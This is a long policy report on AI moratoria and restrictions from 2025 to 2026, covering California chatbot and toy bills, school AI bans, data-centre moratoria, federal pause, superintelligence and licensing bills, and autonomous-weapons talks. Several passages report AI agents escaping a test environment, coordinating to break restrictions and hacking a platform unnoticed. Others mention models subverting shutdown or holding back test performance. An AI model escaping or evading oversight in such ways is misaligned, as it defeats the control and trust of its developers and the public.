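California lawmakers tried in 2025 to restrict children's use of companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering these chatbots to anyone under 18 unless they showed that the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of harming a child, for example by encouraging self-harm (CalMatters, 2025). *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that technology groups lobbied hard against the bill. They argued that children would lose useful tools such as AI tutors.

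Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 13 October 2025. According to Newsday (2025), he wrote that its restrictions were so broad that they "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. He also wrote that adolescents needed to learn to use AI safely. Bauer-Kahan replied that the bill would still have allowed educational tools.

Newsom had a point about the wording. A chatbot that can talk about anything can probably be coaxed into saying something harmful, so hardly any company could have shown that its product was incapable of it. The EU's drafters met much the same problem a few months later and asked for adequate safeguards instead of incapacity. AB 1064 could have done so too:

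> No company may offer a companion chatbot to a child unless it maintains reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent the chatbot from encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexual conversation.

That sentence would have met Newsom's stated objection, but he might have vetoed the bill anyway. His office did not say what changes would satisfy him, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025).

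On the day he vetoed AB 1064, Newsom signed SB 243, a narrower bill by Steve Padilla, a San Diego Democrat. It requires companies to remind children that they are talking to a machine, prompt them to take breaks, and try to prevent sexually explicit images. Two child safety groups had withdrawn their support after amendments that they thought conceded too much to the industry. This report classifies AB 1064 as abandoned.

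Padilla then proposed SB 867, a moratorium on toys that contain a companion chatbot. It passed, and Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. The law bans making and selling such toys until 1 January 2031, when it expires whether or not anyone has written safety standards for them. GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026) summarises it as banning possession, but the statute it reprints bans only possession "with intent to sell or exchange", so families may keep these toys for their own use.

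The bill's age limit changed twice. The first draft from Senator Steve Padilla's office (2025) covered toys for children aged 12 or under. The version that passed the Senate by 39 votes to none covered toys for anyone under 18. The final law covers toys for anyone under 16, which makes it stricter than the first draft.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 867* (2026) lists only two opponents. The Civil Justice Association of California, which campaigns to limit lawsuits, complained that the definition of a toy could cover all sorts of consumer products. Lawmakers partly addressed this by defining a toy as a "physical product" for use in play. The California Retailers Association wanted shops to be liable only if they knew a toy broke the law. Lawmakers did not add that condition, and an injured customer can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

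Supporters relied on tests of four toys by the U.S. Public Interest Research Group, a consumer organisation. A teddy bear called Kumma, which ran on an OpenAI model, told the researchers where to find knives and matches and described sexual practices in detail. But Kumma's safeguards were less consistent than those of the other toys, and one bad product is at least as good a reason for a safety standard as for a moratorium. Children Now, which sponsored the bill, argued that writing such a standard takes time and that children should not use the toys in the meantime.

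A toymaker might exploit a gap in SB 867's definition of "companion chatbot," which comes from SB 243. Under that definition, a chatbot must be able to meet a user's social needs, "including by" sustaining a relationship over several interactions. A company could sell a toy bear that forgets each conversation and argue that it is only a talking toy. A court might disagree, because a bear that chats like a friend for an hour may meet a social need even if it remembers nothing the next day.

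Newsom vetoed a conditional restriction because it might amount to a total ban, then signed a total ban on a smaller class of products. The toy bill faced much less opposition because major technology companies had far less at stake in toys than in teenagers' use of chatbots. It was also much clearer about what it covered. Newsom's argument that adolescents must learn to use AI applies less well to three-year-olds, though the law also covers toys for 15-year-olds.

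### Generative AI in New York City and Los Angeles schools

On 2 September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States announced moratoria on students' use of generative AI. New York City's lasts for the 2026–27 school year and covers nearly 600,000 students from preschool through 8th grade (mostly aged 13 or 14), according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). The mayor's office called it the broadest in the nation. Hours later, Los Angeles said it had blocked the tools for all of its roughly 378,000 students.

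New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* defines generative AI as AI that produces new material, such as writing, pictures or sound, when a user asks for it. Pupils with disabilities and those learning English may keep using the tools they need. Up to 50,000 high school students can take part in supervised trials of five products, most of them for less than an hour a week. Companion chatbots are banned in every grade. Teachers can still plan lessons with AI but may not use it to grade work.

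Los Angeles has no comparable text. Senior administrators imposed the block on their own authority, in the spirit of a June school board vote to limit screen time, as Blume (2026) reports in *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*. Board members learned of it at a committee meeting, as did parents who had come to demand a moratorium. The district had previously let students 13 and over use AI under supervision after a lesson on digital citizenship.

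In practice, the Los Angeles school district's ban covers whatever its web filter blocks. The filter blocks any site or app categorised as an AI tool on district devices, according to Dale, in *LAUSD students barred from AI use*. Students can still use a chatbot for homework on a personal phone, unless the phone is signed in to a district account.

In *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026), Victor Lee, a Stanford education professor, said that generative AI was "hard to disentangle" from other software. It is in translation tools, slide designers and some predictive text, and Google puts an AI summary above its search results. Los Angeles told students not to interact with these summaries, which is difficult because students may read them just by searching. Lee expected disputes over "weird, unexpected edge cases". But neither district waited for a perfect definition, and Kelly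 Clancy, a New York parent who campaigns for limits, said it was "a lazy argument" that AI is in everything and so nobody should try to ban it.

There was little resistance. Julie Samuels of Tech:NYC, a technology industry group, praised the city for listening to all sides and asked only for more time with AI for high school students. Companies lose some customers but don't have to withdraw any products. Meg Leta Jones, a Georgetown professor who thinks the moratoria could lead to safer products, still preferred to let individual schools or communities decide. Both sides can cite research. Some studies have found that AI tutors improve learning, while others link AI-assisted essay writing to weaker critical thinking, according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026).

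Both moratoria count as enacted, but officials can end them as easily as they began them. In April 2027, an advisory group in New York is due to recommend policies for later years. In Chicago, candidates for the school board have been signing a pledge to seek a three-year moratorium.

### What each measure restrains

| Measure | What it restrains | Main opponents | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
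| New York State, facial recognition in schools | Schools' own purchases and use | School boards, security companies | 11 months after Lockport switched its cameras on |
| Illinois, AI therapy | A use: offering therapy to the public | None in the final votes | Six months |
| EU, sexual image tools | The sale and use of tools for one purpose | Few; critics wanted it broader | Four months after it entered the draft |
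| California, chatbots in toys | The sale of a product | Retailers and a group against lawsuits | Just over eight months |
| New York City and Los Angeles, generative AI | Students' use of school software and devices | Hardly any | About three to six months after milder rules |
| California, AB 1064 (vetoed) | Access to chatbots that fail a test of capability | Large technology companies | Not enacted |

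AB 1064 came closest to restricting a capability, because its restrictions depended on what a chatbot could do rather than what its maker sold it for. It was also the measure that large technology companies fought hardest. Either could explain the veto, and this comparison cannot separate their effects.

### Local moratoria on data centres

Dozens of American towns and counties have paused construction of data centres, which house the computers used to train and run AI. In August 2025, for example, the city council of St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year moratorium after residents fought a large project near the wells that supply their drinking water.

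Moratoria on building data centres are much easier to write than a halt on training. A data centre is a building, so a drafter can define it by its purpose, floor area or electricity supply, and an inspector can see whether anyone is putting one up. Local governments already decide what people may build and where, so a council can stop issuing permits while it rewrites its zoning rules, without creating a regulator or a new offence.

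The supporters also don't have to agree about AI. Residents worry about water, noise and electricity bills, while developers and some local officials point to construction jobs and tax revenue. A council can weigh these local effects without any view on how capable the models inside will be.

A local data-centre moratorium restricts an input to AI in only one place. A company that cannot build in St. Charles can apply in the next county, so local moratoria probably affect where companies train their models more than how many they train. A bill introduced in Congress in 2026 would impose a moratorium nationwide.

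## Proposals to pause frontier AI or ban superintelligence in 2026

On 25 March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders (I-Vt.) introduced a bill to halt AI data centre construction nationwide. By early December, members of Congress had also proposed banning superintelligence, licensing advanced models and limiting how fast AI improves. None of these proposals had become law. The federal government did force Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, using its existing power over exports.

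### The data-centre moratorium bill

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) defines an AI data centre as the buildings and equipment on one site, or on connected sites under common control, that meet either of two tests. They meet the first if the owner uses them to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill does not define. They meet the second if they can draw more than 20 megawatts and either use liquid cooling or can supply 20 kilowatts to a single server rack.

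Inspectors could apply the power test before anyone switched the computers on. But the test would also cover a large weather-forecasting supercomputer that ran no AI, and a company might evade it by building ten 19-megawatt centres in different towns. The vaguer test would probably still apply if the company trained AI models at those centres.

The bill would stop new construction and upgrades, so owners might be unable to replace old chips with faster ones. Companies could still train models on the equipment they already have. The bill sets no fine or prison sentence, though the energy secretary could inspect sites, issue subpoenas and make future permits conditional on compliance.

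The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws that met a long list of conditions. The laws would have to require federal approval of AI products before release, give workers a share of the economic gains, and include policies to stop AI from displacing them. New data centres could not raise consumers' electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies, and they would have to create union jobs. Nearby communities could reject them. One of the laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium.

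As with Virginia's facial recognition law, these conditions could not bind later lawmakers. They did, however, give senators who wanted safety reviews for AI but not union rules for builders a reason to vote no.

Because companies might respond to an American moratorium by building abroad, Sanders included a ban on exporting computer hardware for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. Probably no country has such laws, so the ban would cut off almost every foreign buyer, including allies, and give China another reason to make its own chips. The export ban has no end date and could outlast the moratorium.

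Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought public hostility to data centres was largely an outlet for wider economic anxieties. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argued that AI companies should pay for any increase in electricity rates. That would help residents with their electricity costs but would not address Sanders' fears about jobs and human survival. Sanders' bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, whose chair, Ted Cruz, had led the attempt to freeze state AI laws in 2025.

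### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 3 September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill aimed at AI itself. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban on superintelligence. The sponsors had published a one-page summary, but Axios noted that the full text was not yet out.

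As Sanders and Casar describe the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. It would also pause "advanced AI development" until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had established clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence. The United States would also seek international agreements to prevent anyone from building superintelligence elsewhere.

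A government can create a regulator, so this condition for lifting the pause is easier to meet than the "broad scientific consensus" required in the 2025 statement on superintelligence. But it would give the president a good deal of control over the length of the pause. A president could shorten it by appointing an agency head who published lax rules within weeks, or extend it by leaving the agency half-staffed for years.

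Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which normally means the state dissolves the company. The sponsors compared these punishments to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Severe criminal penalties need a precise definition of the crime, because American courts can strike down a criminal law if people cannot clearly tell what it forbids.

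Sanders and Casar argued that they were holding the companies to their own promises. The announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, quoted Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic promising to stop development if they could not keep it safe, but did not mention that Anthropic had withdrawn its promise in February. Its main evidence that the companies were losing control was an incident in July, when over 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet by themselves and coordinated to break their restrictions, which OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

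### What counts as superintelligence

Under the first part of the definition, a system is a superintelligence if its capabilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" in "a broad range of domains or tasks". It also qualifies if somebody could easily modify it to reach that level.

Whether today's best models qualify depends on which human the law sets as the standard. They probably do if the standard is an average adult. Amodei wrote in June that models were writing most of the code at major AI companies, with similar gains in biology, physics, law and translation. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI at about human level.

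The answer is less clear when the models are compared with a good professional. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI tested six recent models in November on tasks drawn from its own research. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. The published definition would not settle a dispute between a prosecutor who cited the coding and a defence lawyer who cited Epoch AI's results.

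A narrow expert system is easier to classify. A program that beats every human at chess is not a superintelligence, because chess is one domain. If a tax program outperformed accountants on 500 kinds of tax return, a lawyer could argue that these are "a broad range of … tasks", even though the program works in one domain. A court would probably reject this argument, and the drafters could prevent it by changing "domains or tasks" to "domains".

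The word "match" is a bigger problem because it extends the ban to human-level AI. If Brockman was right about Astra, the bill would have outlawed it on the day of its release and required the new agency to supervise its destruction. People who want to ban only AI that surpasses humanity could not support this wording. The sponsors' own announcement used a different definition, "surpass human intelligence", which would leave human-level AI legal.

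The explanation attached to the 2025 statement suggests a narrower alternative:

> An AI system that significantly outperforms all humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

This wording would exclude the tax program and every current model. It would also delay the ban until it might be too late to enforce. Supporters of the broader version can reasonably reply that human-level AI would be dangerous enough to ban, because a company could run a million copies of it, and that copies able to do AI research might build something stronger before an inspector arrived.

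A system also qualifies under the second part of the definition if it has "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". This part is closer to what the sponsors fear and does not require comparing the system with human professionals. But no laboratory can test for this capability directly, so evaluators would have to infer it from lesser abilities, such as hacking or evading shutdown. The sponsors give "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" as examples of disempowerment. A chatbot that spread rumours about an election might undermine the government, but it would probably not disempower humanity, so it should fall outside the ban.

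### From "pause" to "pacing"

Most of the AI industry's proposals in 2026 did not ask anyone to stop developing AI. On 4 June Anthropic published a report on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Anthropic argued that the world should "have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", which would not commit anyone to doing either. It also promised research on the systems that a credible slowdown would need.

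The Internet Governance Project, which studies internet policy, called this a revival of the 2023 pause letter. It argued that the United States, China, Russia and others would not trust one another enough to stop, that each would gain by cheating, and that the rest could not force a large country to comply. It considered these problems greater obstacles than detecting violations, which inspectors might be able to do. While trying to set up a neutral body to attribute cyberattacks, the group had learned that rival states are reluctant to commit to such institutions. It also feared that enforcing a pause would require systematic surveillance of computing worldwide.

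Amodei's essay compared AI models to aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration can ground. He wanted outside experts to test the most powerful models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block a model's deployment. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* limited the rules to models trained with more than 10^25 operations by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. Amodei added that AI might soon resemble nuclear weapons material more than aircraft, and that it might then need tougher measures.

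The word "pacing" spread over the summer. *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published on 28 July by more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. On 3 September, five state legislators who had sponsored AI safety laws, including Scott Wiener, the sponsor of California's SB 1047 and SB 53, appealed directly to the companies. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called for a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that the laboratories would negotiate together and outsiders could verify.

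Pacing means limiting how fast capabilities grow without stopping development. It is easier to support than a pause because a company can endorse it and still train its next model. It is also harder to check, because outsiders need an agreed measure of speed to tell whether a company has slowed down enough, whereas anyone can see when a company told to stop has released a new model.

Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and the leaders of rival companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, backed him. President Trump called the issue a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, told the companies to slow down on their own if they wished, but said "we cannot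 have a moratorium on the development of AI" because the United States would lose its edge over China.

Johnson's argument is strongest against a halt that binds only American companies and weaker against an international agreement, which is what the employees had asked for. It also assumes that a company can realistically slow down while its competitors carry on, but Anthropic had dropped its own pledge to pause because it thought slowing down alone would not work.

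In November Amodei published more detailed proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier laboratories would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and host evaluators on site, and the government could block risky training. They would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, but this waiting period is a small moratorium because it would halt one use of one model for a fixed time.

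### Suspicions of self-interest

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. He suspected Anthropic of wanting too much regulation. Some AI safety advocates had reached a similar conclusion about Anthropic a month earlier, but because they suspected it of wanting too little.

On 16 October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing confidentially to members of Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's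 controls. Laboratories could pay their own evaluators if the payment did not depend on the results. The draft would also have overridden some state laws.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, wrote that Anthropic's draft bill would arguably make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model, and that the company's business interests seemed to have prevailed. Anthropic replied that the draft reflected the framework it had published in June. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that after some advocates said they were "viscerally angry", the company said it would revise the text.

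The draft was narrower than the June framework in at least one respect, because it dropped automated research from the list of risks. Anthropic could defend the omission, since in June it had said that automated research worsens the other three risks. The thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion do not show that Anthropic was favoring its own interests either, because a rival bill that Hashim preferred used almost the same figures. But Anthropic did have a motive to restrict the government's power to block models, because the government had just used that power against it.

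The suspicion is also less convincing when a rule would slow Anthropic along with everyone else. The company with the strongest model loses the most from a 90-day wait, though the wait might still benefit an established company if smaller rivals could not afford the evaluators.

### The antitrust suit

On 18 September, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They alleged that public support by the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors, the Associated Press reported.

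American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce. Such agreements raise prices, and a court is unlikely to excuse one just because the companies meant to protect the public. The framework proposed by the state legislators would risk breaking this law because it asked the companies to negotiate a limit among themselves. Public statements alone are weaker evidence of an illegal agreement, since several chief executives can support the same policy without having agreed to do anything, and companies are allowed to ask a government to regulate them.

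Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks on safety. Altman thought safety work did not need to wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published answers from antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Even a weak antitrust suit may discourage companies from meeting to discuss a slowdown. A law requiring a slowdown would largely remove the problem, because companies would no longer be relying on an agreement with competitors.

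### Executive action in June

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary programme. Federal agencies would use a secret benchmark to decide which models were powerful enough to be covered, and developers could give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before release. The Internet Governance Project reported that supporters of market-led development were pleased that the programme was voluntary and that officials had cut the review period from 90 days. A clause in the order stated that nothing in its section authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

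Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic. The company had to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, according to Lawfare, a legal publication. One of them was Mythos, which had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. OpenAI then limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request and got approval for a broad launch on 8 July. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, called the result a licensing system in practice, despite the clause in the order.

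These actions rested on export law, not on any statute about frontier AI. Officials took two models off the market within days, without having to define superintelligence, choose a compute threshold or find a majority in Congress. Such speed is valuable in a security emergency, but the power is easy to abuse because the government had published no standard that a company could meet or a court could check. The Center for American Progress thought OpenAI had agreed to limit its release partly because it had seen what happened to Anthropic.

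The administration continued to rely on executive power. In mid-September Johnson said he and Trump were "summoning" AI leaders to the White House. By early December a White House group called the SI Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, as Hashim and colleagues reported.

### What the three bills could stop

Members of Congress considered several alternatives to a pause or ban. In July, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed letting the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let Washington block unsafe models but would also override state laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe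 models* (2026). Some House Democrats asked Johnson to postpone the autumn recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*).

Three proposals stood out by early December: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a draft SAFE AI Act from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy, and Don Beyer. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models.

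| | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the government could stop | Development, release or internal use of a model (July text) | Release of an advanced model without approval | Release of a model, and growth in capabilities beyond set limits |
| Trigger | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk (July text) | None needed. Release is illegal until approved | Unacceptable danger, or a breach of the limits |
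| Who tests the models | Licensed private organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Sponsors | A Democrat | A Democrat | Two Democrats and a Republican |

The July version of FRONTIER gave the government wide but temporary power. According to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the commerce secretary could restrict a model for 45 days on a preliminary finding and for 90 days on a full one, and would need a new finding to renew the order. The company could demand a hearing at which the secretary had to justify the order, and could then go to court. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day each. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, a limit that might have prevented a repeat of the action against Anthropic.

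*Transformer*, the newsletter Hashim and colleagues write for, considers FRONTIER the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards. An earlier analysis, *Congress moves at tech pace*, argued that the July text would let the government see a lot but act only on large events. A company would have to report a loss of control even if nobody was hurt, but the secretary could halt the model only after finding an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

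The bills would have applied differently to July's incident at OpenAI, in which agents escaped during a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. FRONTIER would have required OpenAI to report the incident, but the secretary could have halted the model only by arguing that a far worse attack was imminent. MONITOR's licence would have come too late, because it is required before release and the agents escaped while the model was still being tested internally. SAFE would probably have offered the best chance of prevention, since its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally, but the agents might have escaped during the evaluators' own test.

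The July text of FRONTIER would have barred states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for frontier models, and was aimed at laws such as California's SB 53. That made it unpopular with some safety advocates and Democrats. The revised version would not override stronger state laws, a change that probably affected its chances. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who had led the original with Trahan, had not formally joined the new version, though Trahan said they were still talking.

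In September, Schiff (2026) argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* for independent monitors inside AI companies. He introduced MONITOR on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. A licence goes further than a monitor because the company must wait for approval. Licensing would also turn the Trump administration's informal approvals into law, which would let Congress state the grounds for refusal.

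Maloy, the only Republican sponsor of any of the three, described SAFE in modest terms. Companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework", she said in the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). She also wanted to leave room for Utah's own safeguards. The draft would go further than her description suggests by making developers liable for harm when their models take unintended actions against other people.

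### SAFE's limits on growth

SAFE would be the first American bill to directly regulate the pace of AI development. Under the bill, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, could require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs used to develop models. It could also require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues concluded that the centre could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

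A limit on capabilities needs a scale on which to measure them. The centre could choose a set of tests and allow a company's best model to gain, say, ten points a year, but the company might then train for the tests or hold back its model's performance. Inputs are easier to count, though better algorithms reduce the effect of limiting them. An invented example shows by how much. If a quantity grows by a factor *g* each year, the time it takes to grow a hundredfold is:

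> years = log(100) ÷ log(*g*)

Suppose a company would otherwise increase its training computation fourfold each year, but the centre allows it only to double. If algorithms did not improve, a hundredfold increase would take 6.6 years instead of 3.3. If algorithms also became three times as efficient each year, the company's effective computation would grow sixfold a year under the limit and twelvefold without it. A hundredfold increase in effective computation would then take about 31 months instead of 22, a delay of only about nine months.

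Gaining nine months may be worthwhile, and a stricter limit would gain more time. The centre could also combine the limit with a rule on human oversight to slow improvements in algorithms. Without such a rule, AI systems that do AI research could weaken any limit on computation faster than officials revised it.

SAFE's other weakness is that most of its measures would not take effect until 18 months after the bill became law, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. If Congress passed it in March 2027, the limits would begin in September 2028. In June 2026, Amodei estimated that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" was likely if existing trends lasted only another year or two. The limits might therefore begin after the growth they were meant to slow.

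An agency needs time to hire evaluators and write rules that survive in court. FRONTIER's July text gave officials 180 days for its three main sets of rules, but none of them involved limits on growth. SAFE's drafters could shorten the wait by writing a temporary limit on computation into the bill, to apply until the centre replaced it. Congress would have to agree on a number. Targeted News Service dates the discussion draft to 2 December, so the sponsors still had time to change it.

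### Public opinion and the midterm elections

A poll for *Transformer* found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown, but "slowdown" could mean a 60-day wait between models, a limit on computation or an outright pause. Voters who like the general idea may oppose a particular law once opponents argue that it would eliminate jobs or give China the lead.

In November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. AI did not seem to decide many votes outside some local races and ballot measures, according to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an analysis in *Transformer*. But campaign groups that favoured AI safety did well, and those funded by the industry did poorly. The analysis concluded that strong AI legislation had become much more likely.

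The election's main effect will be on who controls the committees. From January 2027, Cruz will no longer be able to block hearings on Democratic AI bills in the Senate Commerce Committee, and Johnson will no longer decide what reaches the House floor. Sponsors will also have to reintroduce their bills, because unfinished bills expire with the old Congress.

Trump can still veto whatever they pass, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Democrats alone are unlikely to have that many votes, so the sponsors need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes. Maloy is the only Republican who has sponsored or cosponsored any of the three bills.

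## Autonomous weapons from 2022 to 2026

The CCW's members ended their 2021 review conference free to discuss autonomous weapons but with no plan to write rules for them. Over the next five years, they agreed on a description of the weapons and a list of points an agreement might contain. Most members wanted a treaty, but they could not agree to negotiate one.

### Prohibiting some weapons and regulating the rest

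Supporters of a treaty gradually shifted their goal from banning every "fully autonomous" weapon to prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, proposed this approach in 2021. It wanted to ban weapons whose effects their users cannot predict and weapons that target people, and to limit the targets, location and duration of use for all others. In 2022 France, Germany and five other European countries suggested a milder version that would outlaw only weapons operating entirely outside human control. In 2023 the UN secretary-general and the ICRC's president asked governments to conclude a treaty by 2026.

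The two-part scheme made the old argument over definitions less important. A treaty that banned everything it defined had to leave out the guns that ships use against missiles, or navies would never have accepted it. A two-part treaty could include those guns in its definition because it would only regulate them. But the ban might cover very few weapons, and if it covered only those that nobody can use lawfully, it would forbid only what the laws of war already forbid.

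### The rolling text

In November 2023 the CCW's members told their expert group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to the United Nations (2025). The last phrase let governments discuss the contents of a treaty without conceding that they were writing one. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, put forward a draft in 2024 and kept revising it, so diplomats called it the rolling text.

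The 18 December 2025 version of the *Rolling text* from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if someone set the target's parameters beforehand.

The draft prohibited using weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering or that cannot otherwise comply with the laws of war. It also prohibited using an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited". These rules mostly restated existing law.

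The newer part of the draft said that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to ensure that armies use the weapons lawfully. The phrase combined the Pentagon's term, "judgement", with the campaigners' term, "control", and "context-appropriate" was as vague as "appropriate" in the American directive. But the draft also listed measures that made the phrase more specific. Under these measures, a commander who sends out a drone to destroy tanks should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, for example to five tanks within ten square kilometres over two hours. The drone should not be able to change those limits significantly by itself, and the army should be able to switch it off in time.

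The draft used "should" for all of these measures, making them recommendations. Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that observers at a January 2026 consultation criticized the draft for treating legal reviews, testing and training as recommendations too. They also disliked a clause that let armies keep prohibited weapons for training and for developing countermeasures. In den Bosch said the clause came from the treaty on cluster munitions. One participant answered that the drafters had copied the exception without the accompanying reporting duties.

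The rolling text never included the ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) called this the critical issue that governments had not addressed, but still urged them to use the text as a basis for negotiations.

### Votes in the General Assembly

Supporters also took the subject to the UN General Assembly, where one country cannot block a resolution. In December 2023 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. A year later it adopted another by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions (Klare, *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*, 2024). In November 2025 the Assembly's First Committee, on which every member state sits, approved a third by 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025).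 On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for the next one (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026).

These majorities overstate support for starting treaty talks, because the resolutions of 2023 to 2025 did not call for them to start. The 2024 resolution arranged two days of informal consultations. Alexander Kmentt, an Austrian diplomat central to the talks on that resolution, told Klare he regretted that it lacked a clearer focus on writing international rules. The 2025 resolution asked the CCW's members to finish their set of elements "with a view to future negotiation". By September 2026, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations, fewer than half the number that had voted for the 2024 resolution.

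Even a resolution demanding a treaty would not have bound the CCW, because the General Assembly can only make recommendations to governments and the CCW is a separate treaty that works by consensus. Russia was one of three countries that voted against the Assembly's 2024 resolution, which passed by a margin of 163 votes, but its objection alone could block a proposal in the CCW.

The United States also became less willing to support resolutions of this kind. In 2024 it voted for a resolution on military uses of AI in general, but in 2025 it joined Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia in voting against a similar one. The American delegation said the text risked starting down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

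### The last night of the expert group

The expert group began its last session on 31 August 2026. In den Bosch circulated a new draft of its report that morning, according to a United Nations transcript. By the evening of Friday, 4 September, the group had not finished. In den Bosch stopped the clock, a diplomatic practice that lets a meeting run past its deadline without changing its official date, and asked delegates to reconvene in a different room at 7:30.

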